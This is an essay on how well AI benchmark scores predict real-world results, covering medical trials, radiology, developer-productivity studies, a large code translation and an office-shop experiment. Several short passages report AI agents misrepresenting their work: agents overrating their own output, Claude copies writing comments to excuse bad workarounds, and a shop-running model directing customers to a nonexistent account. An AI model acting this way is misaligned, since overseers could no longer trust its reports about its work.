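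If all 16 answers were independent, Astra's single-try accuracy of 97.8% would give a score of only about 70%. Astra scored much higher because its failures were concentrated on a few questions, which it got wrong nearly every time. For the same reason, requiring only one correct answer in four tries raised its score only from 97.8% to 97.9%. Opus 5.5 rose from 91.2% to 94.2%, but about two thirds of its failures remained.

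Failures on different questions were much closer to independent. The twelve best models scored only about two to eight points higher on the strict measure than they would have if success on one question were unrelated to success on the other three. If professional work follows the same pattern, multiplying success rates across different steps is a reasonable approximation, but rerunning a failed step will help less than the multiplication suggests.

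That comparison warrants caution. The models had no tools, and the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed. About three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images, which matters less in drafting a lease. The models also retried without feedback, whereas a reviewer can say what went wrong. People made mistakes too, answering the original versions of the questions correctly 90.8% of the time, and nobody tested whether they would give the same answer twice.

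### What reviewing costs

Repair takes up a professional's time, which is why Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that GPT-5 would make experts only 1.12 times as fast, although it produced files about 90 times faster than they did. For an expert who tries the model once and redoes the task by hand if the result isn't good enough, the expected time is

E[*T*] = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*,

where *M* is the model's working time, *R* is the time needed to review its file, *w* is its win rate and *H* is the time the expert needs without AI. For GPT-5, *M* was about 4.5 minutes, *R* was 109, *w* was 0.39 and *H* was 404. The expected time is therefore 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. The figure of 90 times is simply *H* divided by *M*.

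The model saves time only if E[*T*] is less than *H*, so *w* must be greater than (*M* + *R*)/*H*. With GPT-5's figures, the break-even win rate is about 28%. Of the older models in the study, GPT-4o won 12.5% of its comparisons and would have slowed experts to 0.87 times their normal speed. The small reasoning model o4-mini won 29.1% and would have made them 1.02 times as fast.

Faster models would hardly change this result. If GPT-5 had produced its files instantly, the speedup would have risen only from 1.12 to 1.14 times. Better work would help much more. At GPT-5.5's win-or-tie rate of 84.9%, with the other figures unchanged, experts would work 2.3 times as fast. But even a model that always succeeded would make them only 3.6 times as fast, because they would still spend 109 minutes reviewing each file. If they could review a file in half an hour, using the model would save time even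 at a 9% win rate.

Patwardhan and colleagues also considered an expert who keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough. This expert works 1.39 times as fast with GPT-5 as without it, but less than half as fast with GPT-4o. The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, however many have failed. If failures repeat as they did in Humanity's First Exam, the gain would be smaller. Patwardhan and colleagues expect a larger one, because an expert would improve the prompt after each failure and get quicker at reviewing.

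The formula may understate the savings. It has the expert start again after every lost comparison, though raters considered most of the losing files usable, and it omits the time a supervisor would spend reviewing a human's work. It may also overstate the savings, because it omits the time spent writing the prompt and assumes that the reviewer never accepts a file that should have failed.

Averages may also overstate the savings. GPT-5 and the other models won less often on longer tasks, so the work experts had to redo was longer than average. Suppose half the tasks take a person 100 minutes and half take 708, and the model wins 60% of the short ones and 18% of the long ones. The averages are still 404 minutes and 39%, but the expected time with the model is now 424 minutes, so the expert would be faster working alone.

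### Are longer tasks harder for AI?

If errors accumulate with every hour of work, success should fall steeply as tasks get longer. METR summarises a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes people. This measure makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are harder for AI.

The Center for AI Safety considered using time horizons for the Remote Labor Index but decided against it. Success rates were flat or rose slightly as human completion time increased. They would have fallen sharply if an AI had a constant chance of failing in each hour's worth of human work. For example, if Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of 29-hour projects under that assumption, it would succeed on about 73% of five-hour projects and only 2% of sixty-hour ones.

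The number of hours a person needs is a poor measure of how many chances an AI has to fail. Brand and Burnham looked at the index's public projects and thought they took people so long because multimedia work involves many fiddly details. One of the longest, a 3D model and five animations of a set of earbuds, took 60 hours. Software can produce some of that detail in minutes. The Center added a second agent because agents tended to be too optimistic about their own output, and this second agent would also have limited the accumulation of errors.

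In coding, by contrast, the Center accepts that longer tasks are harder for AI. Success rates also fell as tasks got longer on GDPval and, slightly, in the MIT study. Length probably matters most when a longer task requires more decisions that depend on earlier ones.

Some work is hard for AI because it requires deciding what is worth doing. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests. One task was to design new evaluations of AI models. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The same models were still improving rapidly at coding.

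### Radiology after 2016

Radiology is the best-known case of AI beating professionals at a central part of their job. Seth recounts in *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted in 2016 that training new radiologists would soon be unnecessary. The forecast seemed reasonable because most scans were already digital and researchers could score a model's readings against expert labels. Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that in 2017 a model called CheXNet, trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of qualified radiologists.

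Many more tools followed. Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026) counts 25 AI radiology products on the US market in 2016 and 253 new approvals in the latest year. Yet Inside Story, citing Mousa's article, reports that US hospitals offered a record 1,208 training positions in diagnostic radiology in 2025, 4% more than the year before, and that vacancy rates were at an all-time high. *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*, Slashdot's summary of the same article, puts radiologists' average pay at $520,000, up 48% since 2015. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* puts it at $571,000.

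Some press coverage uses weaker evidence. The headline of Jones (2026), *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, cites a shortage of 600 imaging technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area as evidence against Hinton's forecast. Technologists operate the scanners, while radiologists interpret the images, so a shortage of technologists doesn't show that employers need more radiologists.

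Radiologists spend only 36% of their time interpreting images, according to the Slashdot summary. They also talk to patients, advise other doctors, teach and manage staff. Interpreting images also depends on other parts of the job. In The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy*, the radiologist John Mongan says the forecasters understood computer vision but not radiology. The meaning of an X-ray may depend on the patient's history, which the radiologist gets from the chart or the treating doctor.

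These other duties can't fully explain why radiologists kept their jobs. If AI had taken over all the image reading and nobody had to check its work, each radiologist could have handled about 1.56 times as many cases (1/0.64), and hospitals with a fixed caseload would have needed 36% fewer radiologists. Either AI didn't take over that much of the reading, or the amount of work grew.

There is good evidence that AI didn't take over radiology. By 2025 only 48% of radiologists used AI, and some models lost up to 20 percentage points of accuracy when used at a different hospital. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports that radiologists use AI to decide which scans to read first, improve image quality and help summarise reports. Radiology's record is therefore strong evidence that success at one task doesn't mean AI will replace the whole job, but much weaker evidence about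 what would happen if AI could reliably do most of the job's tasks.

That possibility is less remote than it was in 2016. Some tools now draft preliminary interpretations and suggest diagnoses, as Wu (2026) describes in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*. Wu argues that people can't safely delegate a task unless they understand it well enough to notice when the machine is wrong. Radiologists who read fewer images themselves will still need that skill, so hospitals may have to teach it separately.

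## What happened when high-scoring medical models met patients and clinicians?

Radiology's job figures show what employers did, but not whether patients fared better where clinics used AI. Medicine has unusually good evidence on that question because its researchers routinely run randomized trials, in which they randomly choose who gets the AI.

### The scores behind the label "medical expert"

Language models first gained a reputation for medical expertise by answering licensing exam questions. MedQA, the most widely used medical benchmark, consists of multiple-choice questions from these exams. A candidate needs about 60% to pass, and leading models now answer almost all the questions correctly.

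OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) tests conversation instead. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians in 60 countries helped build its 5,000 health conversations and wrote the rubrics. GPT-4.1 grades the responses, and The Decoder reports that it agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with one another. OpenAI reported scores of 32.0 out of 100 for GPT-4o, 59.8 for o3 and 67.2 for GPT-5 with reasoning. On the 1,000 hardest conversations, the same models scored 0.0, 31.6 and 46.2. Answers from o3 and GPT-4.1 both scored higher than answers written by physicians, though writing chat replies is a main part of the job for few doctors. The averages also hid weak answers, since scores fell by about a third when only a model's worst answers counted.

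OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a later comparison. Physicians wrote answers to typical health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and a separate panel of physicians compared them with models' answers. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above the physicians' and judged that they less often missed warning signs or failed to ask for needed context.

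Two of the largest field studies so far tested GPT-4o. The model would count as an expert based on its performance on licensing questions, but it earned less than a third of the available points on HealthBench, which was released after the first study had collected its data.

### The Oxford study of the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) tested whether chatbots help ordinary people decide what to do about symptoms. (Andrew Bean also led the review of 445 benchmarks.) In late 2024, the team recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each of them up to two of ten written scenarios to act out. In one, the participant plays a 20-year-old student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema.

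Participants had to choose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, had listed the plausible conditions. The conditions a participant named counted as correct if at least one was on that list.

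The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
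| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming conditions correctly were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies that the control group succeeded just under half the time. There was no detectable difference between the groups in choosing the right level of care.

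The first three rows show where information was lost. The average rate fell by about 26 percentage points between the full scenario and the conversation, because participants left out details or the model misread them. It fell by at least another 34 points because participants did not adopt correct suggestions the models had made. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so participants were hardly better than chance at picking from the suggestions.

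The researchers also read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the participant added more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones as more details arrived. Another gave too much weight to the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the case.

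Two participants with the headache scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency, but only the second participant had said the headache came on suddenly, a classic sign of bleeding around the brain. A doctor would have asked the first participant how the headache began. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites an older study that shows how much such questions help with diagnosis. Doctors reached the eventual diagnosis for 66 of 80 new outpatients from the referral letter and the patient's history alone.

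### Would a cheaper test have predicted this?

Bean and colleagues looked for a benchmark that would have revealed the same problem. They selected 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios and compared each model's score on a topic with its users' success rate. The two were largely unrelated. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on a topic where fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. Some topics had very few questions, such as six for tinnitus, so the comparison could have missed a modest relationship, but MedQA scores clearly did not show how large the problem was.

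GPT-4o then played the patient in 300 conversations. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. The simulated patients were also too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right level of care or none did. Scenarios in which simulated patients struggled to choose the right level of care were only slightly more likely to be hard for people, and the two groups' difficulty in naming conditions was unrelated. These results are a reason for caution about simulated workplaces such as ORGWorld, where software plays the colleagues.

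The study's participants weren't ill, and someone in real pain might describe it more carefully or less carefully than they did. The scoring method probably also inflated the models' scores when they worked alone, because a long list of conditions is more likely to include a correct one than the average of 1.33 conditions that participants named. Neither point affects the comparison with the control group, which also consisted of healthy people answering the same questions. That comparison is strong evidence that these three chatbots, used in this way, did not help.

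### Newer models and real patients

All three models are now old. Much of the evidence on their successors comes from written cases, and it conflicts. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* describes an evaluation in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health product, recommended an appointment within 24 to 48 hours instead of an emergency department in more than half of emergencies. In borderline cases, its advice often became less urgent when the case mentioned a friend or relative who played down the symptoms.

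*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) attributes part of the measured failure to the test format. It compares five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on exam-style prompts that required a letter as the answer and on messages like those a patient might send. Average accuracy was 63.6% on the exam-style prompts and 70.1% on the patient-style messages, so almost a third of the answers were wrong even in the more natural format. The researchers couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself, because OpenAI doesn't offer it in their region.

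*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Google's AMIE system in a Boston primary care practice. AMIE interviewed 100 patients up to five days before their urgent care appointments. The system, which runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro, is designed to track what information is still missing, choose its questions accordingly, and summarise what it has gathered for the patient to correct before it suggests any diagnosis. The Oxford chatbots mostly didn't do this. After the interview, the patient's doctor received the transcript and a summary.

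Eight weeks later, the researchers looked up each patient's final diagnosis. It was on AMIE's list in 90% of cases and among the top three in 75%. Evaluators who didn't know which diagnoses were AMIE's rated them about as highly as the doctors'. They found no significant difference in the safety of the treatment plans, but the doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective.

The equal ratings for diagnosis are weaker evidence than they seem, because the doctors could read AMIE's list before making their own. The patients were also easier than average to interview. The practice had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnancy, mental health complaints, people with more than one main complaint and anyone who could only use a phone. A physician watched every conversation and corrected AMIE's errors with the patient afterwards. None of the 100 conversations met the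 criteria for stopping the conversation, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether AMIE left patients better off. It does show that a model designed to take medical histories can get most of the relevant history from real patients.

### An AI that checks clinicians' work in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed largely by clinical officers, who train for three years and see patients without a doctor present. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check an officer's notes during the visit and warn of possible mistakes, with a red alert for serious ones. OpenAI was a partner in the first large study of the tool, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), which covered 39,849 visits. Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment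 errors than those without it, as judged by physicians who reviewed the notes.

A randomized trial followed between April and July 2025. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the AI tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as determined by experts, occurred in 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others.

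Those raw rates slightly favour the control group, but patients in the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group and 9% of the control group. After adjusting for clinic and officer, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the AI lowered the odds of failure by 23%, with a 95% interval from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. The effect was not statistically significant, but the interval does not rule out a useful benefit.

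The trial was also too small to be conclusive. A trial needs roughly 21,600 patients, more than twice as many as this one analysed, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in failures from 2.0% to 1.5%. It would need even more because patients of the same officer tend to have similar results. For deaths and hospital admissions, which are rarer, Agweyu and colleagues report that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients.

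The trial did find clear differences in the records. Experts reviewed notes from 2,000 visits, and officers with the AI had about 1.7 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and an appropriate treatment plan. Agweyu and colleagues take this as strong evidence of better care. But an AI that comments on notes could improve the notes more than the care, and the results for particular conditions don't rule this out. Correct use of antibiotics, malaria prescribing and treatment of high blood pressure were no better with the AI, though some of these groups had fewer than 200 patients.

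The tool cost about 4 cents per patient and reduced antibiotic spending by about 15 cents. Consultations took a median of 11 minutes in both groups. Independent reviewers found no serious harm they could trace to the AI, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

Some benefits barely show up in an average. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Penda officer, Njeri, who was about to send an infant home when the tool prompted a second look. The baby turned out to have a heart defect. Most patients in the trial had fevers or infections, which most people recover from regardless of what their notes contain. Penda's Robert Korom, who worked on both studies, told TIME after the first that "we probably wouldn't want our clinicians to be completely without this".

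### When clinicians ignore good advice or follow bad advice

Officers often didn't act on the AI's warnings. Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 red alerts. The experts considered about 92% safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the officer's decision about how far to follow the advice was unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

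Doctors in richer countries have the same difficulty. In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 US physicians a set of difficult cases. All of them could use their normal references, unlike the doctors Microsoft compared with MAI-DxO, and half could also use GPT-4. Their median diagnostic scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. A later trial by the same group did find an improvement in decisions about treatment. In an earlier study of chest X-rays, radiologists were no more accurate with AI than without it, and the AI alone was more accurate than either group.

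The opposite failure, relying on a model too much, is more dangerous. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians on skin cases. They made 736 decisions in total, each before and after seeing a model's answer. The physicians weren't told that the study included cases where the answer or its citations were wrong. The model raised their accuracy overall, but they also relied on it when they shouldn't have.

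A hospital therefore can't use the separate scores of a doctor and an AI to predict how well the doctor will perform with the AI. That depends on whether the doctor can tell good advice from bad, which a benchmark of the model alone doesn't measure.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The clearest success so far comes from image-reading software rather than a language model. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, AI estimated the risk for each scan, sent most scans to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas for them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results for almost 106,000 women randomly assigned to AI-supported or standard screening.

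Earlier analyses had shown 44% fewer readings and 29% more cancers found, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). But finding more cancers isn't necessarily good for patients, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a clear mammogram. If the AI had found only harmless extra cancers while missing dangerous ones, interval cancers would have risen.

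There were 1.55 interval cancers per thousand women screened with AI and 1.76 per thousand screened without it. This 12% difference could easily be chance, as the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method if they could rule out a 20% increase, and they narrowly could. Screening with AI also caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and gave no more false alarms. ICT&health's headline claim about aggressive cancers goes further than these results. There were 75 invasive interval cancers with AI and 89 without, but Gommers and colleagues present those counts only as description.

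MASAI's results apply to a job that hospitals had reorganised around AI, in which at least one radiologist still read every scan. The trial is good evidence that AI can replace much of the second reader's work in breast screening, but it did not test AI without a first reader.

### Two earlier disappointments

Google's software for detecting diabetic eye disease had matched specialists in the laboratory. In 2020 Emma Beede and colleagues at the company described how 11 clinics in Thailand used it. Nurses often took the photographs in rooms that weren't dark enough, and the software rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, even when the nurse thought their eyes looked healthy. Slow internet connections held up the queue, and some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because a referral could mean a long journey.

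The other system was a warning model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that the medical records company Epic had supplied to hundreds of US hospitals. Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it in 2021 on 38,455 hospital stays. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. It missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, yet raised alerts for 18% of all patients, a rate at which staff soon learn to ignore them.

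### Which shortfalls would a better model fix?

The failures had four kinds of cause, and they differ in how much a more capable model would help.

| Cause | Where it appeared | What a better model could change | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction with the user | Oxford study | It could ask for missing symptoms and give one clear recommendation | People can still withhold details or disregard the answer |
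| Different patients or images | Thai clinics, Epic's sepsis model | It could read darker photographs and make predictions that hold up across hospitals | Each hospital has to check the model on its own patients |
| Workflow | Thai clinics, Penda, doctors with GPT-4 | Fewer false alarms could earn more trust | Slow connections, long journeys and busy staff |
| Choice of outcome | Penda trial | Very little | Treatment failures are rare and depend on much besides the visit |

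Better accuracy would have helped Epic's model most, because its predictions were poor at that hospital. It is less clear how much a better model would have helped in the Oxford study, where participants named a relevant condition about half as often as their chatbot mentioned one. If that ratio stayed the same, even a model that mentioned a relevant condition in every conversation would lead only about 50% of its users to name one, roughly the same share as people with a search engine. The ratio should improve if newer models offer one well-supported answer instead of two or three guesses, and GPT-5.5 Instant's ratings suggest that newer models also ask better questions. But the physicians who gave those ratings were judging the answers, and only a trial with patients can measure whether patients act on those answers.

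Hospitals choosing a model today will almost always have to rely on trials of an older one. Agweyu and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o from May 2025 and published their results in June 2026, by which time OpenAI had released GPT-5.5. Hospitals can reasonably expect the newer model to have more medical knowledge, but they have much less reason to expect their staff to heed its warnings more often than Penda's staff did.

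## What happened when high-scoring models did software and office work?

Outside medicine, the best evidence comes from software. Programmers keep dated records of almost every change they make, and AI developers test their models on coding more than on any other work.

### METR's 2025 trial

Before asking maintainers to judge test-passing code, the evaluation organisation METR ran a randomized trial of AI coding tools in early 2025. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, mostly bug fixes and new features, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, most used the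 code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they believed they had saved 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning who knew the study's design had predicted savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

Benchmark scores would have misled people in the same direction. Anthropic had reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 62% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. But that figure describes an AI working alone and graded by tests, and it doesn't measure how long a skilled developer needs for the same work. As with GPT-5's files on GDPval, AI's code saves time only if it is right often enough to make up for the time spent checking it. Saving time is harder when the developer already works quickly unaided, so people who know their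 own code very well have the least to gain.

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the shortfall and found evidence for five, including the developers' familiarity with the code, the size of the projects, unwritten knowledge about them, and the AI's unreliability. The shortfall therefore came partly from the model and partly from the setting. They did not conclude that AI slows down programmers in general.

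### Why METR could not simply repeat it

In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second trial that used newer tools and covered more than 800 tasks, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both results are in the direction that rising benchmark scores would suggest, but both intervals include zero.

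METR considers the new figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

Holding back even a few such tasks can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves 5% of the time, and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. AI would halve the total, from 38 hours to about 19. If the developer withholds the long task, the measured saving will be 5%.

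METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long each task had taken. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than the raw figures. That seems likely, but the trial is weak evidence of how much larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) starts from an overall speedup of 6% and reaches about 20% under assumptions chosen to favour AI.

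The earlier trial had some of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant describes holding back important or daunting tasks in case the coin toss ruled out AI. The 19% slowdown is a fair estimate for the tasks developers submitted, but it may not apply to the ones they held back.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents reported a smaller increase in the value of their work, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. Speed can increase more than value if, for example, a researcher uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in a tenth of the time but the project didn't need one.

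The respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around when the developers in the first trial were slower with AI but believed they were faster. The two groups did different work, so the estimate and the trial result could both be right, but the developers' mistake is a good reason not to take self-reports at face value. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

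### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit its engineers' spending on AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

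The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase in the number of pull requests.

To estimate how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with coworkers' output in the same month. Output rose by about 12% when a developer adopted AI and reached 1.46 times its earlier level as use accumulated. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at the same time, so it may or may not have come from AI. AI could therefore have raised output to between about 1.5 and 2.1 times its earlier level, but two stricter methods gave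 average increases of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Developers also chose how much to use AI, and productive people may use it more.

Human review did not keep up with the number of pull requests, which tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. By the end, automated reviewers were checking 84% of pull requests.

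Programmers reverse a change when someone notices a fault soon and undoing the change is easier than patching it. The steady rate of reversals is therefore reassuring about sudden failures, but it is little evidence about problems that emerge slowly. The number of pull requests that fix bugs grew faster than the number of pull requests overall, and He and colleagues could not tell whether the bugs were in old code or new. They found, however, that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

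Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. This fits the slowdown METR found in large, mature projects. To predict either result, a benchmark user would have needed separate scores for old and new codebases, and for developers who know the code and those who don't.

### From writing code to shipping it

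More pull requests don't necessarily mean more software that people use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, and compared what the two did afterward. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

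| What the researchers counted | Level after adopting AI, compared with matched developers |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Press reports quote the 2.8-fold rise in coding activity as a 180% increase, but software releases rose by only 30%.

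Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing code or deciding what to include. If human effort stays the same while the earlier stage's output grows without limit, the next stage's output can grow at most by a factor of

(1 − *θ*)^(*σ*/(*σ* − 1)).

Here *θ* is the percentage by which a stage's output rises when its input from the previous stage rises by 1%, and *σ* measures how easily that input can replace human effort. The formula applies when *σ* is below 1. The researchers estimate *σ* at 0.25, so code is a poor substitute for review. If *θ* is 0.5, even unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by only 26%. If *θ* is 0.9, the limit is 115%.

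Counting releases may understate the benefit, because a team that publishes a new version every month makes twelve releases a year however much it puts into each. But data from four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, suggest a similar bottleneck. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, yet total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, and the researchers can't tell which. They also couldn't measure software that companies build for their own use.

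These results are consistent with the high coding scores, because most coding benchmarks end when a change passes its checks, and AI did greatly increase the number of changes. But so far, anyone who used a pass rate to forecast how much more software a company would ship would have greatly overestimated the increase. Berndt and colleagues call for evidence on whether such scores predict related outcomes, and releases are one outcome that could be tested.

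### A million lines of Rust in 11 days

The most impressive success so far is the translation of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, chose Rust because its compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had caused crashes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), he estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. With a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, the translation took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at list prices. The original had 535,496 lines, and the change added just over a million.

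Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, and at least two others looked for faults. The reviewers saw only the change, not the reasoning behind it, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. They caught errors in code that compiled and looked plausible, including one that would have freed the same memory twice.

Sumner supervised the work throughout. He spent about three hours with Claude working out how to translate common patterns, tried the method on three files before running it on all 1,448, and spent most of the 11 days watching the output. When the copies began undoing one another's work, or wrote long comments to excuse bad workarounds, he changed their instructions rather than the code. Before merging, he checked by hand that the tests were actually running.

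Bun's full test suite, which makes about a million checks, passed on all six platforms. Sumner reports that the rewrite introduced 19 faults, all since fixed. Several came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig always runs the code inside a certain kind of check, but Rust's equivalent skips it in the version that users receive. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, so he has an interest in reporting a success. But Willison (2026), an independent programmer, found evidence in his own copy of Claude Code that Anthropic was already shipping the rewritten Bun to customers.

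Coding benchmarks were a good guide here because the job closely resembled a benchmark task. The old program specified what the new one should do, and the tests could check the result in any language. Most programmers don't have such a complete specification. The rewrite is strong evidence that models can carry out very large, well-specified projects under an expert's supervision, but weaker evidence about whether they can decide what to build.

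OpenAI describes a project in which three engineers directed its Codex agent for five months, starting with no existing code. The project produced about a million lines of code and 1,500 merged pull requests. That is about 100 pull requests per engineer per month, more than twice the rate at the company that He and colleagues studied. However, a new codebase designed around agents is the most favourable setting for them, and the number of pull requests doesn't measure how useful the software is.

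### Anthropic's office shop

Fewer good experiments have tested AI on office work. In one of the best documented, a small experiment in spring 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set prices, contacted suppliers and answered customers, while people did the physical work.

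*Project Vend* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the model was good at finding suppliers for unusual products but lost money. It ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. At one point it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the model to run a vending business.

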